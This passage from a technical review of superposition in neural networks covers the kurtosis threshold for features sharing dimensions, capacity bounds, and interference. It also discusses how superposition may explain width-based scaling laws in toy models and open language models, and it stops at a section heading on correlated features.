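The error $\tilde y - y$ contains a term $(|w_i|^2 - v_i)\,x_i^2$ for each feature and a term $2(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_ix_j$ for each pair. These terms are uncorrelated, and the best bias cancels their average, so the expected loss is the sum of their variances:

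$$L = (\kappa - 1)\sum_i \big(|w_i|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i\ne j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average of $x_i^4$. For a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, this is the kurtosis, which is large when most of the variance comes from rare, extreme values. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3.

The second sum is interference, which in this model consists of products $x_ix_j$ that appear in the output but not in the target. By the definition of dimensionality $D_i$, the squared overlaps of feature $i$ with all the others add up to $|w_i|^4(1/D_i - 1)$. The loss is therefore

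$$L = \sum_i\Big[(\kappa-1)\big(|w_i|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2|w_i|^4\Big(\frac{1}{D_i}-1\Big)\Big].$$

Each bracket involves only one feature's length and dimensionality. The features now compete only because their dimensionalities have a limited total.

### Why the shares add up to at most the rank

Scherlis and colleagues proved that this total cannot exceed the rank of $W$, the number of dimensions that the feature directions span. Ivanov and colleagues later gave a shorter proof. Let $A = WW^T = \sum_j w_jw_j^T$. The denominator of $D_i$ is then $w_i^TAw_i$. Let $A^+$ be the pseudoinverse of $A$, which undoes $A$ within the space that the feature directions span and sends anything perpendicular to that space to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the squared dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their squared lengths. For the vectors $A^{1/2}w_i$ and $(A^+)^{1/2}w_i$,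 it gives

$$|w_i|^4 \le (w_i^TAw_i)(w_i^TA^+w_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_i \le w_i^TA^+w_i.$$

The terms on the right add up to the trace of $A^+A$. This matrix projects onto the span of the feature directions, and the trace of a projection is the dimension of the space it projects onto. Hence

$$\sum_i D_i \le \sum_i w_i^TA^+w_i = \mathrm{rank}(W) \le m.$$

For the regular pentagon, $A$ is 5/2 times the identity matrix, so $A^+$ is 2/5 times the identity and $w_i^TA^+w_i = 2/5$ for each unit vector. This equals each feature's dimensionality, so the five dimensionalities add up to the limit of 2.

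When features are arranged less evenly, their dimensionalities add up to less than the number of dimensions in the space. For example, the vectors $w_1 = (1,0)$, $w_2 = (0,1)$ and $w_3 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ have dimensionalities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2, which add up to 11/6. The terms $w_i^TA^+w_i$ are 3/4, 3/4 and 1/2, which add up to 2.

The inequality also has a statistical meaning when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. $D_i$ is then the squared correlation between $x_i$ and the simple linear readout $w_i\cdot h$, and $w_i^TA^+w_i$ is the share of the feature's variance that the best linear readout explains. So the inequality means that reading along $w_i$ cannot do better than the best linear readout. Scherlis and colleagues derived the interpretation of $D_i$ and suggested the one for $w_i^TA^+w_i$, which follows from the standard formula for linear regression.

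### Allocation by marginal benefit

In the quadratic model, a larger $D_i$ never increases the loss. Scherlis and colleagues also proved that for any set of shares between 0 and 1 that adds up to $m$, there is a $W$ that achieves it. The best network therefore uses all $m$ dimensions, and the remaining problem is how to divide them among the features.

The features share a fixed total capacity. If a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for feature 2 than for feature 1, moving some from feature 1 to feature 2 lowers the total loss. At the best allocation no such move helps, so all features with a share strictly between 0 and 1 have the same marginal benefit, which is the reduction in loss per unit of added capacity. A feature with a whole dimension may have a higher marginal benefit because its share cannot grow, and a dropped feature may have a lower one because its share cannot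 shrink.

Once each $|w_i|^2$ has its best value for a given share $D$, the marginal benefit of capacity for feature $i$ is

$$B_i(D) = 2v_i^2\left(\frac{\kappa-1}{2+(\kappa-3)D}\right)^2.$$

It equals $v_i^2(\kappa-1)^2/2$ when the feature has no capacity and $2v_i^2$ when it has a whole dimension.

### The kurtosis threshold

Whether features share dimensions depends on whether the marginal benefit $B_i$ rises or falls with $D$. When the kurtosis is above 3, $B_i$ falls, so the first part of a dimension reduces the loss more than the last part does, and features of intermediate importance share dimensions. When the kurtosis is below 3, $B_i$ rises, so adding capacity reduces the loss most for features that already have some. The $m$ most important features then get a dimension each, and the network does not represent the rest. At exactly 3, $B_i$ is constant, and if all features are equally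 important, every way of dividing the full $m$ dimensions gives the same loss.

The threshold also explains why, in the linear model of Elhage and colleagues, storing three features as a triangle gave the same loss as dropping one of them. When all features are equally important, that model's loss has the same form as the quadratic loss at $\kappa = 3$, up to a constant factor, however sparse the features are.

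Sparsity matters in the quadratic model because it raises the kurtosis. Suppose a feature is nonzero with probability $p$ and is then $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. Its variance is $p$, so scaling it to variance 1 makes its active values $\pm1/\sqrt p$. The kurtosis is then the average fourth power, $p\times 1/p^2 = 1/p$, which equals the threshold of 3 at $p = 1/3$. At $p = 1/2$ the kurtosis is 2 and allocation is all or nothing. At $p = 0.05$ the kurtosis is 20, and the marginal benefit falls from about $180v_i^2$ to $2v_i^2$ as the feature goes from no capacity to a whole dimension. Giving a small fraction of a dimension to a minor feature that has none can then reduce the loss more than giving the same fraction to a major feature that already has most of a dimension.

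Scherlis and colleagues worked out the boundaries for the case where all features but one have a coefficient of 1. With six features in three dimensions and the $\pm1$ distribution, their formulas give the following limits for the remaining feature's coefficient.

| Activation probability | Kurtosis | Dropped below | Whole dimension above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.63 | 1.43 |
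| 0.05 | 20 | 0.16 | 2.16 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | 2.43 |

At $p = 1/3$, the feature jumps from having no dimension to having a whole one as its coefficient passes 1. When features are rarer, it shares a dimension over a range of coefficients, and this range widens as they become rarer still. The upper end of the range never passes 2.5, so a feature with a larger coefficient has its own dimension however rare the features are. Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with six features and three neurons, and the resulting phase diagram agreed with the calculation.

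The value $p = 1/3$ is specific to this distribution. If active values are uniform between $-a$ and $a$, the kurtosis is $9/(5p)$ and sharing begins below $p = 0.6$. If they are Gaussian, the kurtosis is $3/p$, so any sparsity is enough. A feature can pass the threshold without ever being zero. For example, the Laplace distribution has heavier tails than the Gaussian and a kurtosis of 6.

Shi and colleagues warn against applying the threshold to another model without checking how the features are centred and what the loss measures. For example, once centred, on-off features have a kurtosis of $1/(p(1-p)) - 3$, which exceeds 3 when $p$ is below about 0.21. But in the two-feature ReLU example, sharing a dimension between on-off features lowered the loss for $p$ up to about 0.38.

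### Large blocks instead of small polytopes

In the quadratic model, as in the ReLU model, important features get their own dimensions, unimportant ones get none, and sparse features of intermediate importance share dimensions. But Scherlis and colleagues found that in the quadratic model, all the sharing features sit in one large block with overlaps throughout, rather than in small perpendicular subspaces as in the ReLU model.

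They explain the difference by what each arrangement constrains. In one large block, the shares can take any values that add up to the block's dimension, but each feature's squared length must be proportional to its share. This same proportion minimises the quadratic loss, so the constraint does not increase the loss. With small blocks, the shares within each block must add up to a whole number, but the network can scale each block's vectors independently, which seems to help the ReLU model.

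If all features are equally important, though, minimizing the quadratic loss does not determine the shape, so small shapes are still possible. Six features arranged as three antipodal pairs of equal length have the same shares and lengths as six features spread evenly through three dimensions, so both arrangements have the same loss.

Jermyn, one of the co-authors, looked for a more general rule in *Toy Models and Tegum Products* (2022) by considering how to split a space into equal perpendicular subspaces. With more subspaces, fewer pairs of features overlap, but the remaining overlaps are larger because each subspace has less room. The best number of subspaces depends on how steeply the loss rises with overlap. If it rises slowly, the loss depends mainly on how many pairs overlap, so many small subspaces are best, but if it rises steeply, the largest overlaps dominate and a single large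 space is best.

A commenter, Aryan Bhatt, found an error in the original derivation. Jermyn then repeated the calculation numerically for 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, using a more accurate formula for the overlaps. A single space became preferable when the loss grew slightly faster than the square of the overlap. The quadratic model is close to this boundary because its interference grows exactly as the square.

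Jermyn applied the same idea to the ReLU model. When features are very sparse, a negative bias removes small interference, so only large overlaps cause much error and the model should use fewer, larger subspaces. This fits the progression from antipodal pairs to shapes in two and three dimensions as features became sparser. However, the argument compares only ways of partitioning the space. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda pointed out that eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart in a plane also include many perpendicular pairs, and Jermyn agreed that some other arrangement might do better than a partition.

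The type of block affects how easy the neurons are to interpret. An antipodal pair can be rotated onto a single neuron, which then responds to only those two features. No rotation does this for a large block, so its neurons mix many features.

### How the activation function changes the phase diagram

Scherlis and colleagues also trained both kinds of model with squaring, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) as activation functions. In their own model, they changed the function in the target as well as in the network. All three versions of that model had phase diagrams of the same general shape, with a sudden jump from dropped to fully represented features at mild sparsity and a region of gradual sharing at higher sparsity.

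The reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues had a wider region in which features shared dimensions, and over much of it a feature's dimensionality stayed close to 1/2, the value for an antipodal pair, instead of changing steadily with importance. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This did not happen with six features in five dimensions, or in the model that adds up its neurons' outputs.

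So the activation function only partly explains how features share dimensions. Sachan had seen large differences between activation functions when replicating the reconstruction model's phase diagrams, but changing the activation function had much less effect on a network that computes a sum. A prediction about sharing must also account for what the network outputs and how the loss scores it.

### Saturated capacity and eigenspaces

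The quadratic model uses its full capacity because minimizing the loss requires it. Nobody has derived this result for the ReLU model, but the ReLU models that Ivanov and colleagues trained came close to using their full capacity. Their theorem that features fall into perpendicular groups assumes that the model uses all of its capacity.

The groups follow from the Cauchy–Schwarz step in the proof above. For the total to reach the rank of $W$, every feature must satisfy $D_i = w_i^TA^+w_i$. That happens only if $Aw_i = \lambda w_i$ for some number $\lambda$, which means that $w_i$ is an eigenvector of $A$, a vector that $A$ stretches without turning. The directions with the same $\lambda$ form an eigenspace. In a saturated model, each feature therefore lies within one eigenspace, and the groups are perpendicular because different eigenspaces of $A$ are perpendicular.

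In the uneven arrangement of three features, the matrix $A$ stretches the direction $(1,1)$ by a factor of 2 and leaves $(1,-1)$ unchanged. The third feature lies along $(1,1)$, so it reaches its upper bound of 1/2. The first two lie outside both eigenspaces, so each falls short of its bound by 1/12.

Scherlis and colleagues had proved essentially the same result in 2022, in the form of the blocks described above. Ivanov and colleagues add a measure of how a feature's squared length is spread over the eigenspaces, which also works when saturation is imperfect. They prove that when the overall shortfall is small, only a limited amount of capacity can belong to badly placed features. For example, if the shares add up to 99% of the rank, then the upper bounds of features that fall at least 20% short of them make up at most 5% of the total for all features.

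They also tested a consequence of the theorem. Within one eigenspace, a feature's dimensionality should equal $|w_i|^2/\lambda$, so plotting dimensionality against squared length should give a straight line. Across more than three million features from the trained models, the relation held best when features were often active. In the sparsest models, a few features were spread over several eigenspaces. Since the straight line follows mathematically from saturation, this test mainly confirms that the models were close to saturated and is not independent evidence for a particular geometry.

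The theorem also allows many arrangements of features within an eigenspace. Suppose a model stores 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs of unit vectors in 30 dimensions. Then $A$ is twice the identity matrix, and the whole hidden space is a single eigenspace. This satisfies the theorem, but the theorem does not explain why the features formed pairs. In another example from Ivanov and colleagues, eight features in three dimensions can form a cube or a square antiprism with the same dimensionality of 3/8, yet trained models produce the antiprism. They can tell such shapes apart after training by the symmetries of their dot products, but this method does not predict which shape will form.

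Saturation also doesn't guarantee that a decoder can recover the features, since pairs of features that point the same way can use up all $m$ dimensions too. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove recovery results for on-off features by also limiting the largest overlap. They count recovery as correct when the ReLU readout is positive for exactly the features that are on. If the directions are spread nearly evenly and no two overlap much, recovery is correct with high probability for random inputs with up to about $m/\log n$ active features, ignoring constant factors. A guarantee for every combination of active features requires a stricter limit of about $\sqrt m$, and they prove it for evenly spread directions whose overlaps all have the same size.

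Applying these results to a language model would require knowing its feature directions, since each $D_i$ depends on the overlaps with all the other features. Ivanov and colleagues have checked saturation only in toy models. Even correct shares would describe only how the network stores its features. Shi and colleagues note that they would not show that later layers use those features.

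## Features of unequal frequency and the effect of width on loss

The experiments so far mostly gave every feature in a model the same frequency, but the frequencies of real features vary widely. In English text, for example, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, counting from the most common word, a pattern called Zipf's law. Most of the experiments also did not measure how quickly errors shrink as the hidden layer gets wider. This matters for language models, whose loss falls roughly as a power of their size, a pattern called a neural scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used a toy model to study whether superposition could explain part of this pattern.

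### Controlling the amount of superposition

Liu and colleagues kept the architecture of the standard model but varied the features' frequency instead of their importance. Feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, and when active, its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. All errors are weighted equally, so a rare feature contributes less to the loss only because it is active less often. The features are numbered from most to least frequent, and $E = \sum_i p_i$ is the average number active at once, usually 1.

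Their largest models had $n = 10{,}240$ features and widths from 8 to 1,024. In some of these models frequency fell linearly with rank, with $p_i$ proportional to $n - i$. In others it followed the power law $i^{-1.2}$ or shrank exponentially, as $e^{-i/400}$. In smaller models, with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, they used $p_i \propto i^{-a}$ and varied the exponent $a$ from 0 to 2. A larger $a$ makes frequency fall more steeply with rank.

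Feature frequencies also affect how much superposition a model develops, so Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control superposition separately. This common training technique shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and with enough of it, the model drops features that it would otherwise store with overlap. The researchers also tried negative weight decay, which pulls the length of every feature direction towards 1, so that even rare features keep a direction.

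A feature counted as represented if $|w_i|$ was above 1/2. The exact threshold mattered little because most lengths were close to 0 or 1. Nearly all $n$ features pass this test in "strong superposition", compared with only about $m$ in "weak superposition". This is a looser standard than the earlier definition of superposition because it does not test whether a decoder can recover the features.

### Weak superposition: loss from missing features

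Suppose a model represents the $m$ most frequent features perfectly and outputs zero for the rest. The average squared value of an active feature is 4/3, so the loss is

$$L = \frac43\sum_{i>m} p_i.$$

The loss is therefore proportional to the total frequency of the features left out. For $p_i \propto i^{-a}$ with $a > 1$, an integral approximates the sum:

$$\sum_{i>m} i^{-a} \approx \int_m^n i^{-a}\,di = \frac{m^{1-a} - n^{1-a}}{a-1}.$$

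When $n$ is much larger than $m$, the second term is negligible and the loss falls as $m^{1-a}$. Doubling the width then halves the loss at $a = 2$ but reduces it by only 13% at $a = 1.2$.

Other distributions do not give power laws. With exponential frequencies, the loss falls as $e^{-m/400}$. With linear frequencies, it is proportional to $(n-m)^2$, so a width of 1,024 leaves out 81% of the total frequency. When $a = 1$ (Zipf's law), the share of total frequency left out is about $1 - \ln m/\ln n$. With 1,000 features, that share is two thirds at a width of 10 and one third at a width of 100.

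The trained models in weak superposition closely matched this account when Liu and colleagues used the number of features each model actually represented. In the runs closest to the ideal case, the loss fell with an exponent near $a - 1$. Too much weight decay disrupted the power law because it also removed features the model had room to represent.

Guo and colleagues found that the biases of dropped features usually settle at negative values, so the model outputs zero for those features. A positive bias would give a slightly lower loss, because it can output the feature's average value. But once the output is zero, small changes to the bias do not affect the loss, so training does not move it. The extra loss is negligible for rare features.

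### Strong superposition: loss from overlaps

When a model represents every feature, its errors come from interference. The minimum interference depends on how evenly $n$ directions can spread through $m$ dimensions.

Take $n$ unit vectors and the matrix $A = WW^T$ from the capacity proof. Its trace is $n$, so its $m$ eigenvalues add up to $n$, and their squares add up to at least $n^2/m$. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of $(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$ over all ordered pairs, including the $n$ pairs in which $i = j$. The average squared overlap between different vectors is therefore at least

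$$\frac{n^2/m - n}{n(n-1)} = \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)} \approx \frac1m \quad\text{when } n \gg m.$$

This is a form of the 1974 Welch bound, which vectors reach when they form a tight frame. Randomly chosen directions come close, because the squares of a unit vector's $m$ coordinates add up to 1, and for a random direction each square has the same average, $1/m$.

Without the ReLU, an average of $1/m$ per pair is still too much interference. With 10,240 features in 1,024 dimensions, a single active feature of value 1 causes a total squared interference of $n/m - 1 = 9$, while outputting zero for everything would give an error of 1.

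A negative bias removes most of this. The typical interference on one readout is $1/\sqrt m$, so let the bias be $-t/\sqrt m$ for some number $t$. If the overlaps are roughly Gaussian and the vectors keep length 1, the total error is about

$$\frac{t^2 + n\,g(t)}{m}.$$

The term $t^2$ comes from the active feature, whose output the bias lowers. The term $g(t)$ is the average of $\max(0, z-t)^2$ for a standard Gaussian variable $z$, and it measures the interference that the bias does not remove. For 10,240 features, $t = 3$ is close to the best choice and gives an error of about $11/m$, or 0.011 at a width of 1,024 and 0.022 at 512. The best $t$ depends on the number of features but not on the width, so the bias greatly reduces the error, but doubling the width still halves it.

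The large models followed this rule closely. The table's middle column gives the ideal result for weak superposition, and its last column gives the exponent $\beta$ that Liu and colleagues measured by fitting $L \propto m^{-\beta}$ to the models with strong superposition.

| Frequency of feature $i$ | Loss with weak superposition | Fitted $\beta$ with strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{-i/400}$ | $\propto e^{-m/400}$ | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
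| $i^{-1.2}$ | $\propto m^{-0.2}$ if $n \gg m$ | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| $n - i$ | $\propto (n-m)^2$ | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

At the same width, the models with strong superposition also had lower losses.

### Why steep frequencies change the exponent

The argument for $1/m$ treats all overlaps alike, but a model can reduce its loss by giving frequent features more room. In the small models with strong superposition, the exponent stayed near 1 as long as $a$ was below about 1.5. With steeper frequencies it rose, and Liu and colleagues summarise the pattern as

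$$\beta \approx \max\{1,\ 2(a-1)\}.$$

The proposed explanation divides the features into two groups. The more frequent features had directions longer than 1 and small, fairly even overlaps, whose average square was close to the Welch bound. There were roughly $m^2/2$ of them, about the largest number of directions that can all have equal overlaps in $m$ dimensions. The remaining features had shorter directions and overlapped more with one another, in some cases almost completely.

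In the worst case, the model recovers nothing useful about this second group. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of features ranked below $m^2/2$, which falls as

$$(m^2)^{1-a} = m^{-2(a-1)}.$$

This exponent is twice the one for weak superposition because the number of well-represented features grows as $m^2$ instead of $m$. At $a = 2$, doubling the width would cut the loss to a quarter.

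However, this does not explain why the loss follows the *larger* exponent. If the loss were the sum of a $1/m$ term and an $m^{-2(a-1)}$ term, the term that shrinks more slowly would dominate in wide models. For $a = 1.2$, the exponent would then be 0.4, but the measured value was about 1. So the rarer features must have a lower loss than the worst case when $a$ is below 1.5, and interference among the frequent features must shrink faster than $1/m$ when $a$ is above 1.5.

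Liu and colleagues suggest that training prioritizes the most frequent features when frequencies fall off steeply, but they observed this rule and could not derive it. They also tested widths of 50 to 150 with 1,000 features, where $m^2/2$ exceeds $n$ and no feature has to belong to the crowded group. The exponent still rose when $a$ was above 1.5, though by less than $2(a-1)$ would require. They concluded that dividing features into two groups is too simple, and that the room a feature gets probably shrinks steadily as its frequency falls.

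### From partial to full representation

Liu and colleagues obtained strong superposition by pulling every direction towards length 1. Guo and colleagues removed this pressure to see when minimizing the loss alone would lead a model to represent every feature. As described earlier, narrow models left some features out even when all features were equally frequent and important.

To count the represented features without choosing a threshold, Guo and colleagues used the participation ratio

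$$r = \frac{\big(\sum_i |w_i|^2\big)^2}{\sum_i |w_i|^4}.$$

If $k$ directions have the same length and the others have length zero, then $r = k$. Unequal lengths lower $r$. For example, if half the features have a squared length of 1 and the other half have 1/2, then $r$ is 90% of the number of features, even though every feature is represented.

With 10,000 equally frequent features, $r$ grew steadily with width until it reached $n$. Guo and colleagues call the two sides of this transition partial and full representation. They place the transition at the critical width $m^*$, where the two clusters of lengths become one.

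Partial representation is different from weak superposition. In the partially representing models, $r$ was always greater than $m$. When features are rare, a model with exactly $m$ perpendicular features can always lower its loss by adding another feature in the direction opposite an existing one, as in the two-feature example. So weak superposition needs something else, such as weight decay, to stop the model from representing extra features.

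The critical width depends on the cost of representing a feature compared with the cost of dropping it. With values uniform between 0 and 2, dropping a feature costs about $4p/3$, whatever the width. If the model represents all features, each one costs about

$$\frac{2pE}{3m}\ln\frac nE.$$

The factor $E/m$ reflects interference from the $E$ features active at once. The logarithm arises because most features are inactive on any input, and the bias must be large enough to keep nearly all their outputs at zero. That bias also distorts the active features.

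The two costs are equal at $m = \tfrac12 E\ln(n/E)$. But adding a feature also increases interference for all the others, which doubles the width required:

$$m^* \approx E\ln\frac nE.$$

For 10,000 features with 50 active on average, the formula gives about 265, and the trained models had reached full representation by a width of 350. It assumes that $E$ is large but much smaller than $n$. Apart from a constant, it has the same form as the compressed sensing bound $k\log(n/k)$ for recovering $k$ active features.

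The loss behaves differently on the two sides of the transition. Well below $m^*$, most of it comes from dropped features, so it is proportional to $E$ and falls only slowly with width. Well above $m^*$, the total loss is about

$$\frac{2E^2}{3m}\ln\frac nE,$$

so the inverse-width rule holds. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues saw it over such a wide range. With $E = 1$ and 10,240 features, the formula gives a critical width of about 9, and their smallest model had a width of 8. This is only a rough guide, since their frequencies were unequal and $E$ was small.

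Liu and colleagues found that the loss was roughly proportional to $E$ for $E$ from 1 to about 7.5, while Guo and colleagues found nearly quadratic growth in full representation. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the experiments measured different effects of $E$ and used different frequency distributions and ranges of $E$.

Guo and colleagues derived these formulas by treating interference as Gaussian, which slightly overestimated the loss in full representation. Trained models had fewer large positive overlaps than a Gaussian distribution would produce. Their average squared overlap was already as low as possible, but making large overlaps negative could still reduce the loss, because the ReLU removes negative interference on inactive features.

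#### Variable activation strength

Doubling every feature's value leaves the best $W$ unchanged, doubles the best biases and quadruples the loss. Changing how much a feature's value varies relative to its average can change the representation.

Guo and colleagues kept the mean of active feature values at 1 and increased their standard deviation $\sigma_v$ from 0, where every active feature equals 1, to about 0.58, where values range uniformly from 0 to 2. More variation increased the loss but lowered the critical width, so models represented all features at smaller widths. A numerical version of their theory reproduced both trends. For general $\sigma_v$, the simple formula for $m^*$ includes a factor of $4\sigma_v^2/(1+\sigma_v^2)$, which rises with variation, so it wrongly predicts a larger critical width. Guo and colleagues attribute this error mainly to the nonlinearity of the loss.

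#### Unequal frequencies

When feature frequencies followed a power law, models represented common features first and rare ones last. A steeper power law increased the critical width, because the rarest features contributed less to the loss and so were represented only in wider layers. It also lowered the loss, because the model gave frequent features a larger share of the hidden dimensions.

The transition between represented and dropped features was clear only for exponents up to about 1, so Zipf's law, with an exponent of about 1, is close to the limit of where the distinction applies. At an exponent of 2, lengths varied continuously from feature to feature even in narrow models, with no natural line between the two groups.

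Guo and colleagues also found that, among the features a model represents, more frequent ones have slightly shorter directions. These features receive less interference, so they need less negative bias and less extra length to make up for it. Liu and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in strong superposition, where frequent features tended to have lengths above 1. The difference could be due to their training method, which pulled lengths towards 1, or to their frequency distributions, many of which were steeper.

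### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the inverse-width rule in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with models of about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Since nobody knows the features of these models, Liu and colleagues used tokens in their place. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write. Each token has its own direction in the output head, the final matrix that converts a hidden vector into a score for every possible next token. The vocabularies contain more than 50,000 tokens, while the hidden layers have at most a few thousand dimensions.

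Every token had a direction of nonzero length, so Liu and colleagues classified all the models as in strong superposition. Token frequencies followed a power law with $a$ close to 1, for which the toy model predicts $\beta = 1$. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as $1/m$, but the data were noisy and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them.

Instead of squared error, language models train on cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a model assigns to the correct next token. Liu and colleagues argued that this difference should not change the exponent. If the final hidden vector points exactly along the correct token's direction and all overlaps are small, the width-dependent part of the loss is approximately proportional to the squared overlaps.

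They evaluated the models on four collections of text and fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\beta}} + L_0,$$

with the same $C$ and $\beta$ for all models. $L_0$ had a separate value for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection, and it includes the uncertainty that remains because text is never fully predictable. The fitted exponent was $0.91 \pm 0.04$. By that estimate, doubling the width removes about 47% of the loss that depends on size. Published results for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, implied a similar exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

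These numbers are close to the prediction, but they are weaker evidence for its mechanism than they may seem. Any fifty thousand directions in 4,000 dimensions must have an average squared overlap of at least about $1/m$, and random directions would show the same trend. The measured overlap is close to this minimum, which does show that the token directions are spread fairly evenly.

The output head is also only one part of the network, and Shi and colleagues judge that measurements there do not identify what causes the loss to scale throughout a model. Features inside the network may have quite different frequencies from tokens. If feature frequencies fell with an exponent of about 1.9, weak superposition would also give $\beta \approx 0.9$. The fitted exponent is therefore evidence for strong superposition only if tokens are a good stand-in for the features that limit the model.

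It is also unclear why language models would have strong superposition without the special training term that produced it in the toy model. Liu and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy encourages it, because giving an unlikely token a direction that overlaps negatively with the others helps keep its probability low.

### Width, depth and the sources of scaling laws

A further difficulty is that wider language models are usually deeper too. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, proposed a formula that separates the two:

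$$L - L_0 = c_m\,m^{-1} + c_\ell\,\ell^{-1} + c_\tau\,\tau^{-1/3}.$$

Here $\tau$ measures the amount of training, $\ell$ is the number of layers, and the other symbols are constants to be fitted. They attribute the width term to interference between features, and the depth term to many layers that do similar work and whose errors average out.

A model with these proportions has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters. If that number is fixed, the loss is lowest when the width term is twice the depth term, which makes $m$ proportional to $\ell$. Both terms then fall as $1/m$, so a fit to models of this shape would give an exponent of 1 for width, even though a third of the size-dependent loss came from depth. The Farseer models have this shape, and Liu and Gore note that the two constants cannot be determined separately from the data.

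Liu and Gore therefore turned to model families whose proportions vary. The Pythia data were consistent with the formula, but only six models were large enough to use in estimating the width term, the depth term and $L_0$, and Liu and Gore describe this evidence as less conclusive. They regard the larger Chinchilla set as better support. In both cases, the main fits set the exponents to their predicted values and estimated only the constants. This shows that the formula is compatible with the data, but it is a weaker test than estimating the exponents as well. Liu and Gore report that fits with free exponents also work well.

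#### Exponents from the data

Most other theories attribute scaling laws to power laws in the data. In the simplest version, a model learns features or skills in order of frequency, and a larger model learns more of them. The calculation is the same as for weak superposition, and the exponent depends on the data. If strong superposition is responsible instead, changing the frequencies should mostly change the constant $c_m$ rather than the exponent, at least until the frequency distribution becomes steep.

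There is good evidence that data statistics also matter for how loss falls with the size of the training set. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted this relationship by measuring how quickly correlations between tokens in the text fade with distance and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched the results of GPT-2 and LLaMA style models trained on two text collections.

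This concerns models limited by data rather than width, so it does not refute the inverse-width rule. It conflicts more directly with Liu and Gore's claim that the training exponent is fixed at 1/3. According to them, language statistics predict an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for dataset size, which fits early training, while later training is closer to 1/3. They suggest that each theory may be right for a different stage.

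*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) makes a similar distinction for toy models. Without superposition, the exponent for training time depended on the data's statistics, as the exponent for width does in weak superposition.

#### The shape of the model

*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the inverse-width result as a starting point but argues that width alone is an incomplete explanation. With a fixed number of parameters, making a model wider means removing layers, so reducing representation error this way may make processing worse.

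Researchers trained small language models in 152 shapes across twelve sizes, from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. For each model, they measured how strongly its outputs respond to small changes in the input and how much those responses overlap in direction, then combined the two measurements into a single number, $F$. They argue that a good shape keeps useful responses while amplifying errors less, which should give it both a low loss and a low $F$.

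At each of the five largest sizes, from 10 million parameters up, loss and $F$ had a correlation of at least 0.95 across shapes. At smaller sizes the correlation was weak or negative. Among the best shapes, the number of parameters alone predicted loss better than $F$ did. The link to error amplification is an interpretation, because Sun and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in a simpler regression problem but did not change error amplification directly in a language model.

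The best shapes that Sun and colleagues found also differ from those that Liu and Gore predict. The best depth rose from 6 layers in the smallest models to 40 in the largest. In a fit to all the shapes, depth grew as the 0.46 power of the number of parameters and width as the 0.27 power, while Liu and Gore's formula predicts the 1/3 power for both. The small scale of the experiment may explain the disagreement, since the formula applies to large, well-trained models and none of these had more than 50 million parameters. Sun and colleagues also did not match computation between shapes or tune training separately for each depth, so they do not recommend their fitted proportions for large models.

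## Correlated features: from synthetic pairs to internet text

In most of the models described so far, features switched on independently, which real features rarely do. Fur and ears tend to appear in the same photographs, while a sentence is almost never in both French and Korean. Interference depends on which features are active together, so correlations should affect which features can share dimensions without interfering much.

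### Sets that switch on together or apart

Elhage and colleagues built two kinds of data to study correlated features. In a correlated set, a single random draw decides whether all the features are active or none are, and each active feature then gets its own value between 0 and 1. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time, and a random draw picks which one.

With one hidden dimension and zero biases, a model given two equally important features, each active with probability $p$, can store them in opposite directions, store them in the same direction so that both outputs are the average of the two inputs, or drop one. The table below gives the expected loss for each option, with the earlier results repeated in the "Independent" column for comparison.

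| Arrangement | Never active together | Independent | Always active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 0 | $p^2/3$ | $p/3$ |
| Same direction | $p/3$ | $p/3 - p^2/4$ | $p/12$ |
| One feature dropped | $p/3$ | $p/3$ | $p/3$ |

Representing two features as opposite directions fails only when both are active, so it is perfect for anticorrelated features. When the features always occur together, it is no better than dropping one. The best use of a single dimension is then to give both features the same direction, because the average of their values is a fair estimate of each.

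Elhage and colleagues trained models with two correlated pairs of features and two dimensions ($m = 2$). The features within each pair took perpendicular directions, and each feature shared its axis with a feature from the other pair. Features then interfere only when both pairs are active, which gives a loss of $2p^2/3$, or about 0.0017 at $p = 0.05$. Merging each pair onto its own axis would give five times that loss. When the researchers used two anticorrelated pairs instead, the features within each pair took opposite directions.

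Three correlated pairs do not fit into two dimensions this way, so the models arranged the six features as a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. Elhage and colleagues summarise that models make correlated features perpendicular if there is room, place them close together if there is not, and merge them into one direction if there is even less.

The hexagon is surprising because the same models would not store six *independent* features that way. Correlation reduces the interference between features in this arrangement. Neighbouring unit vectors in a hexagon have a dot product of 1/2, so an independent feature that is active alone adds half its value to both of its neighbours. If a correlated pair is active with values $x_1$ and $x_2$, the outside neighbour of feature 1 receives $(x_1 - x_2)/2$, because it lies 60 degrees from feature 1 and 120 degrees from feature 2, and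 the two contributions cancel on average.

### Merging into principal components

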